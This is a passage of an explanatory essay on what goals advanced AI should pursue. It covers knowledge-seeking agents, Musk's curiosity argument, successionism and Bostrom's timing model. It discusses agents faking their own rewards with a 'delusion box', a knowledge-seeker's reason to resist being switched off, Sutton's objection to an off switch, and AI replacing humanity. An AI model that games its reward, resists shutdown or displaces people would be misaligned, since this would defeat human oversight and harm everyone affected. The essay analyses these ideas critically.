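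*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) removes this fault by rewarding *information gain*, the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair and that it always lands heads. It then has 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails would prove that the coin is fair, a gain of the whole bit. Heads would raise the probability of the trick coin to two thirds, a gain of 0.08 bits. The expected gain from the toss is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, further tosses gain nothing, although each still has a Shannon entropy of 1 bit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of agent coincide when the possible environments are all deterministic.

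Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, that it does not treat noise as information, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. It would also have little to gain from the encryption device, because with unlimited computing power it could get at most the 256 bits of each key, and nothing if it regarded the choice of key as pure chance.

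### Why such an agent would not deceive itself

An AI might also cheat by tampering with its own senses. Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, which lets an agent run any program it likes between the world and its own observations. They compare four ideal agents:

- A reinforcement-learning agent sets its observed reward permanently to the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent feeds itself the observations that would show it had reached its goal.
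- An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box produce something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone.

If the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box once it is two thirds sure that the box exists. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such incentive, because it chose the box's program and so learns nothing from the output. Suppose that environments with a delusion box have a total initial probability of 1/8, and that the actual environment among them has a probability of 1/1,000. The agent can at best establish that a box exists by using it, which cannot bring *ρ* below 1/8, whereas observing the world outside can bring *ρ* down towards 1/1,000.

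Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it, and they claim only that the optimal agent will not use the box *consistently*. Their argument also depends on the agent knowing what the box contains. Yudkowsky's device works on an agent with limited computing power because the secret is outside the agent. Still, knowledge has a clear advantage over reward here, because false observations do not help an agent learn about the world.

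### How it would treat other beings

A knowledge-seeker's utility depends only on what it has observed and which possibilities this rules out. Other beings affect its utility only as things to study, helpers or obstacles. Pain itself does not lower its utility, and causing a famine may be the quickest way to learn how a city behaves during one. Monod's ranking of knowledge above happiness seemed to allow harmful experiments, and this agent's utility function sets no limit on the harm they may do.

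An AI that maximises knowledge or compression would have some reason to preserve things, because burning an unread library or wiping out an unexamined species destroys evidence. But that reason disappears once the AI has learned all it can, or if a recording would serve as well as the original. Elon Musk's argument that a curious AI would find humanity worth keeping depends on people remaining more informative than anything the AI could make from the same resources. Even if they did, the AI could study them without letting them be free or happy, and it might need only a small sample.

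The proof about traps does little to protect other beings, because a trap here means a situation in which the agent can no longer learn. The extinction of whales would not be a trap for an agent that could still explore the rest of the universe. Being switched off would end the agent's learning, so the agent would have a reason to resist it. Ring and Orseau find that once the environment can alter an agent's program, the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker somewhat more timid, while a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box may behave as if it cared only about survival.

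The good results about noise and self-deception also apply to agents that no computer can run. A real machine would have to approximate information gain with limited computing power, so it could mistake noise for something learnable or learn large numbers of trivial secrets.

### Tegmark's candidates for a final goal

The physicist Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, asked which goals would stay well defined however much an AI learned. An AI built to maximise the number of souls in heaven might discover that there are no souls. He worried that "the meaningfulness of human life" could turn out to be undefined in the same way. Goals that refer only to arrangements of particles do not have this problem, and he listed several:

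- the fraction of all matter that has the form of a particular organism, such as human beings or a species of bacterium
- *causal entropy*, a stand-in for the number of future opportunities
- the AI's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, measured by Tononi's integrated information

He also considered ordinary entropy but rejected it, because without gravity it leads to a uniform universe where nothing changes. His list does not include organised complexity. Logical depth could reasonably be added because it has an exact definition, but only after someone fixed a way of encoding physical things as strings.

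Tegmark thought consciousness might be special because a universe without it would be meaningless by most reasonable definitions. But he doubted that an AI should maximise it, since 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are not better than 9 billion happy ones. The same comparison counts against maximising knowledge or complexity, because the larger population could easily know more and have more complex minds.

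He concluded that nobody had yet found a final goal that was both definable and desirable. Human beings are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so he expected that a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal could better achieve it by eliminating us. His first candidate, filling the universe with human beings, is a partial exception because it requires human beings to exist. But they might all be unconscious, and none of them need be anyone alive today.

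| What the AI maximises | An outcome that would score very highly | Who would be there to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A uniform universe in which nothing changes | Nobody |
| Correct predictions | Observations simple enough to predict perfectly | At most the AI |
| Compression progress | Machines that encrypt zeros and reveal the keys | At most the AI |
| Logical depth | Very long computations that nobody uses | Perhaps nobody |
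| Integrated information | Vast grids of logic gates | The grids, if Tononi is right and they feel pleasure |
| Total welfare | Copies of whichever happy mind is cheapest to run | The copies |

### What is due to the goal and what to maximising

Welfare could be dangerous to maximise, although the table might suggest that it alone is safe. An AI that maximised total welfare might also replace everyone alive with a monoculture of happier minds. If it worked from a flawed measure, such as people's reports of their happiness, it could fake the reports, just as the goal-seeking agent fakes its success. These dangers come from pursuing one quantity without limit.

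An AI that pursued its goal only in moderation would stop when it had done reasonably well, and would not take over resources that people were using. It would have little reason to replace humanity, whether its goal was welfare or compression. But a moderate AI that cared only about knowledge would have no objection to a painful experiment on one person if the result was informative, while a moderate welfarist AI would count the pain against the experiment. The knowledge-seeking AI's indifference to suffering is therefore a fault in the goal of knowledge itself, at least when that is the only goal. Moderation reduces the resulting harm but gives the AI no reason to avoid it.

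The encryption device, by contrast, exploits the gap between bits saved and knowledge gained. A better measure could in principle close that gap, as information gain does for an ideal agent. But improving the measure would also reduce the AI's need for anyone else. If knowledge is good whoever has it and each discovery counts only once, as in Nagel's way of counting, the AI could hold all of it alone. A universe with one vastly knowledgeable machine and no other minds would then fully satisfy the goal.

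## Proposals for what advanced AI should value

Elon Musk expects that an AI whose goal is to understand the universe would preserve humanity, because humans are interesting. He launched the company xAI in July 2023 to build such an AI. In the launch discussion, he called a "maximally curious" and truth-seeking AI the safest kind (transcript published by Readwise). He also said that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

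### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An AI that wants to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it.
2. One of the things it will want to know is how humanity develops.
3. Eliminating humanity would get it only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and would lose the information that humanity contains.
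4. Therefore it will want humanity to survive and grow.

He said that these are probabilities and not certainties, and that trying is better than not trying.

Musk's account of what is valuable has shifted. Fortune (2024) reported him in January as saying that the more we expand consciousness, the better we can understand the universe, which makes consciousness a means to knowledge. In the 2026 interview he said that "the important thing is consciousness", and that people should act to maximise the future extent of consciousness and intelligence. He wants human beings to be part of that future but expects them to have less than 1 per cent of all intelligence. He has also named appreciating beauty as a goal of xAI's model Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*.

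Musk does not expect people to control such an AI, and he repeated this in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, a programming company he had just bought. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he concluded that his own company must build technology for automatic control before its rivals do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason for having to build powerful AI first.

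Patel suggested that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans were three separate aims. Musk answered that understanding the universe requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that Musk expects AI to be intelligent and conscious. If so, AI could understand the universe without humans. Patel also pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics, to show that someone can be rigorous about physics and still serve a cruel cause. Musk said that these scientists were stuck in systems they could not escape, which may excuse some of them but does not answer Patel's point.

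### Interesting people might be few or unhappy

An AI that is curious about people would still need only as many of them as it takes to learn what it wants to know. It might learn most of what human beings are like from ten thousand people and regard the remaining eight billion as repetition. Musk pointed out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, and Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation and that he would tell it to. That instruction would be a second goal, added because curiosity does not guarantee that an AI would care about this expansion.

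Interesting lives also don't have to be good ones. Historians find the siege of Leningrad more interesting than a quiet year in a prosperous suburb, but nobody would choose to live through the siege. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* points out that an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture. Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy themselves if an AI arranged humanity to be as interesting as possible.

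A defender can answer that interference spoils the observation. Someone who wants to know how wolves live in the wild doesn't put them in a cage. Video Highlight's *Elon Musk xAI "Maximize Understanding of the Universe"*, a summary of a video defending Musk, makes this point and suggests that the AI might just watch while humans work things out. This gives the AI a reason to leave some people alone, but it might still experiment on others, as a scientist who studies wild wolves may also want some in a laboratory. It also gives the AI a reason not to help people, since a cure for malaria would disturb the observation as much as a new disease would.

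Mowshowitz also distinguishes understanding things from having interesting things to observe. He says the easiest way to know where humanity is going is to make sure it goes nowhere. Suppose an AI wants to know the largest possible share of the facts about some world, and it knows 900 out of 1,000. If it destroys the things that 50 of the unknown facts were about, its share rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, though it has learned nothing. An AI that wanted to know as *many* facts as possible would not have this incentive. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" fits both goals.

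### Something more interesting might replace them

Musk usually compares humanity with rocks, but an AI could turn the same matter and energy into many other things. Patel asked why it would not prefer those, and Musk replied that many copies of one robot are not very interesting. He wants a variety of types of consciousness as well as a large amount of it, which brings him close to the Saturation View. Mowshowitz asks why the AI would not make its robots different from one another. If it values variety, a million new kinds of mind may offer more of it than humanity does.

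Musk's best argument here is that an AI already using the rest of the Sun's light would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share, which is less than a billionth of the total. Even a slight interest in people might then be enough to protect them. The argument is weaker early on, when the AI has not yet left Earth and people use much of the land and electricity available to it. It also fails for an AI that maximises, which would take even a one-billionth gain unless it valued humanity more than whatever it could build in humanity's place.

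Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and they doubt that it would be curious in the human sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that chess programs win without feeling a drive to win. An AI might likewise learn about the world and test hypotheses without being fascinated by anything. If it did value fascination, it would have better ways to get it than keeping humans. In another supplement, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they add that people tend to start from a pleasant outcome and look for reasons an AI might want it. This explains why such arguments are popular, but an argument found through wishful thinking may still be sound.

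### Losing interest

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who defined compression progress, has argued for years that people need not fear superintelligent AI. A 2017 article in The Hindu took its headline from him, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. According to a summary of a later interview on VoiceRank, he predicted that AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins and will want to protect life.

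But on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and will lose interest once they understand it, as anybody does. He expects other AIs to be their most interesting sources of information after that. His theory of compression progress predicts this loss of interest.

In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber treats AI's lack of interest in humans as a reason for calm. He argues that most beings care mainly about others like themselves, with whom they can cooperate or compete, as politicians care about politicians and frogs about frogs. Musk is reassured because he expects AI to be interested in us, and Schmidhuber partly because he expects that it mostly won't be. Neither interest nor lack of interest protects anyone by itself. Engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir are mainly interested in other people, but this doesn't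 protect the animals in the valley.

One could reply on Musk's behalf that humanity can never be fully understood because it keeps changing. Perhaps the only way to learn what happens in the next thousand years of human history is to let it happen. In that case the AI would have a lasting reason to keep some people. But it would have the same reason to keep any other process it could not predict, including artificial societies of its own design. And if a detailed simulation of human history counts as letting it happen, the AI could run one instead of keeping the original people.

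### The case for successors

Some people would not object to AI replacing humanity if the AI were good enough. The best-known academic among them is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reposted part of an October 2025 press essay, quotes him comparing AIs to children. He said that parents would not want a button that switched their child off for misbehaving, yet people assume they should be able to control AI. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct. He thinks humans are the most interesting part of the universe "right now", but that this might change.

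Sutton starts from nearly the same judgement as Musk but reaches the opposite conclusion. If humanity deserves a future because it is interesting, then anything more interesting has a stronger claim to that future. Sutton's comparison with children does not fully support this conclusion. Parents hope that their children will outlive them, but they do not think their children are entitled to kill them. Nor would a parent who found a more interesting child be entitled to replace the first one.

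Sutton has also argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government that could prevent it, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen, and whether it will be good depends on what the successors are like.

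Daniel Faggella, a writer and podcaster on AI, uses the term *worthy successor* for a mind so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main requirements are that the successor be conscious and that it be able to keep expanding its powers and exploring new ones. The second resembles the growth of complexity that Smith thought might be life's goal, but the first rules out a machine that feels nothing, however vast or intricate it is. A being with both traits could still be miserable or torment others, so a welfarist would want to add conditions about how it and everyone else fares.

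Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, is less selective. Its founding texts argue from physics that life arises because matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use up energy, and that intelligence and markets continue this process on a larger scale. The founders therefore want civilisation to grow and use more energy, and they have no special loyalty to biological minds. Many people who adopted the label only want faster economic growth for humans. Taken as ethics, the argument from physics has the fault noted earlier in Smith's theory, because it treats a tendency as a goal. It also measures progress by energy use, which Vidal and Delahaye rejected as a measure of complexity.

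| Proposal | What seems to carry the value | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Consciousness and intelligence, of many types | A universe with few or no minds |
| Sutton | Being the most intelligent or interesting | Holding back more capable minds |
| Faggella | Consciousness with ever-growing powers | A successor that feels nothing or stops growing |
| Effective accelerationism | Growth in energy use and intelligence | Stagnation |

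An appeal to intelligence can also favour humans over machines. Fortune reported in 2024 that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, would like to see a trillion humans in the solar system because there would then be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any given time. But if the achievements are what matter, the rest of the trillion people are mostly a means of producing them, and it would be better to have a machine that composed as well using less energy.

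Yudkowsky and Soares reject succession on grounds that many of its supporters could accept. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they, like some others, would feel betrayed if humanity created thinking and feeling machines only to enslave them. They object to the particular AIs that developers are likely to build, arguing that an AI might do any of a vast number of things and that very few of these involve building a flourishing civilisation. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore has as much reason as anyone to oppose building an unworthy one. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that people are not yet at the mercy of AI's opinion of them, because they can still call for an international ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not persuade someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent mind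 is worthy, but that view implies that a brilliant torturer would be worthy too.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

Proposals for successors include the interests of minds that do not exist yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people matter. He leaves future people for later work, along with digital minds and other questions he calls arcane.

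In the simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately with a probability *x* of disaster then raises life expectancy if

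(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking. The result depends heavily on the gain in lifespan. If success meant only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

Few people face a choice between developing superintelligence now and never developing it, so Bostrom next assumes that the risk falls while safety researchers work. Waiting has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day. The table gives some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates, assuming a year of life counts the same whenever it is lived.

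| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent in the first year. In that row, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. Another year would then lower the risk by just under 2 percentage points, but this gain would be roughly offset by each person's 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year and missing a launch with an 81 per cent chance of success.

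Discounting later years usually lengthens the delay. A discount of 3 per cent a year raises it from 9.4 years to 11.3, and if safety makes no progress, it is then best never to take a 50 per cent risk. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the 11.3-year delay falls to 6.7 years. Some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and then much more slowly. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the fast progress does. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it. He warns that a badly designed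 pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

People would prefer different launch dates for superintelligence. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay further. Bostrom considers the opposing view that a life is already full at about seventy years and that more years add little. On that view, the delay should be much longer, because the young have much to lose and the old have little to gain. He rejects this view because he thinks life seems complete in old age mainly when old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

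Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, although the model implies that someone of his age should be more impatient than the average person. People can also object to how the model adds up lives. It assigns the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The average is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than 40, so both count as worthwhile in the model. Many people who might accept the gamble for themselves would consider the plan monstrous.

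Bostrom himself states the more important limit. He recalls showing in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. If a trillion people could live after us, each percentage point of extinction risk means ten billion fewer expected lives, which is more than the number of people now alive.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build AI do not instruct it to maximise information, complexity or welfare. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does not adopt a single ethical theory. It lists many considerations for Claude to weigh, including people's wellbeing, access to information, creative work and the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. It asks Claude to be honest and to act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept. For now,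 it also gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to help users find the truth without pushing an agenda, and to present different viewpoints fairly.

Truth matters in both documents, but mainly as something owed to the people who use the system. Neither document permits an AI to sacrifice those people for a discovery. The documents also don't provide a population axiology, so a model that followed either one faithfully would still have no ranking of Crowd and Library.

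A model's behaviour may differ from its instructions, and researchers have begun to measure what it seems to prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a scale of values to the answers. They varied the numbers in the outcomes to estimate how many lives of one kind a model would trade for a life of another kind. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in the United States, a ranking no developer had asked for. These exchange rates compare lives with lives, but researchers could use the same method to learn how a model weighs knowledge or art, for example by asking it to choose between ten lives and the only proof of a theorem. However, a model's answer to a forced choice may not predict what it would do if it had the power to act.

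### What to do with a distant galaxy

Suppose an AI could send a probe to a lifeless galaxy 2.5 million light years away, where machines would build whatever the AI thought best. Nobody's rights would be at stake, and the positions on what AI should value would differ about as much as they can.

| What the AI values | What it builds there | What it puts first on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | As many happy minds as possible, probably copies | Preventing extinction |
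| Welfare and variety | Happy minds of as many kinds as possible | Preventing extinction, and keeping many ways of life |
| Knowledge, with each discovery counted once | Instruments, and enough minds to interpret the results | Research and the protection of evidence |
| Organised complexity of the whole | Structures with a long history, whether or not they feel | Protecting species, languages and archives |
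| Every existing thing, as in Floridi's ethics | Additions that destroy as little as possible | Repair and conservation |
| Musk's consciousness and intelligence | Many types of mind, some of them human | Building a truth-seeking AI |
| Faggella's worthy successor | Conscious minds whose powers keep growing | Finding out which AIs are conscious |
| Growth, as in effective accelerationism | Machines that use all the energy of its stars | Building faster |
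| The welfare of people alive now | Nothing, unless they want it | Curing disease and ageing |

The last row follows from the distance, because a probe would need at least 5 million years to get there and send anything back. Even people with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be long dead by then. If only these people's welfare counts, the galaxy matters only if they care now about what happens to it.

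The positions in the table differ much less in their near-term advice. Nearly all support medicine, science and the avoidance of war, if only because a ruined civilisation could not send out probes. The main dispute is about speed. If the galaxy's resources will last 10 billion years, a century's delay wastes one part in a hundred million. Lowering the risk of losing them all by one percentage point is worth a million times as much as avoiding that delay, so people who value the galaxy for its future welfare, knowledge or complexity should accept the delay if it lowers the risk even slightly. Almost everyone alive now, however, would die before a century's delay ended.

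What counts as losing the galaxy also depends on the theory. An AI that killed everyone on Earth and then filled the galaxy with intricate machinery that felt nothing would have wasted the galaxy according to the total view and by Musk's and Faggella's standards. Someone who valued only organised complexity could regard the result as a success. The dispute could continue for some time after the launch, because a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 25,000 years later than a radio signal sent at the same moment. New instructions sent within that time would arrive before the probe, but they would help only if the machines still accepted them.
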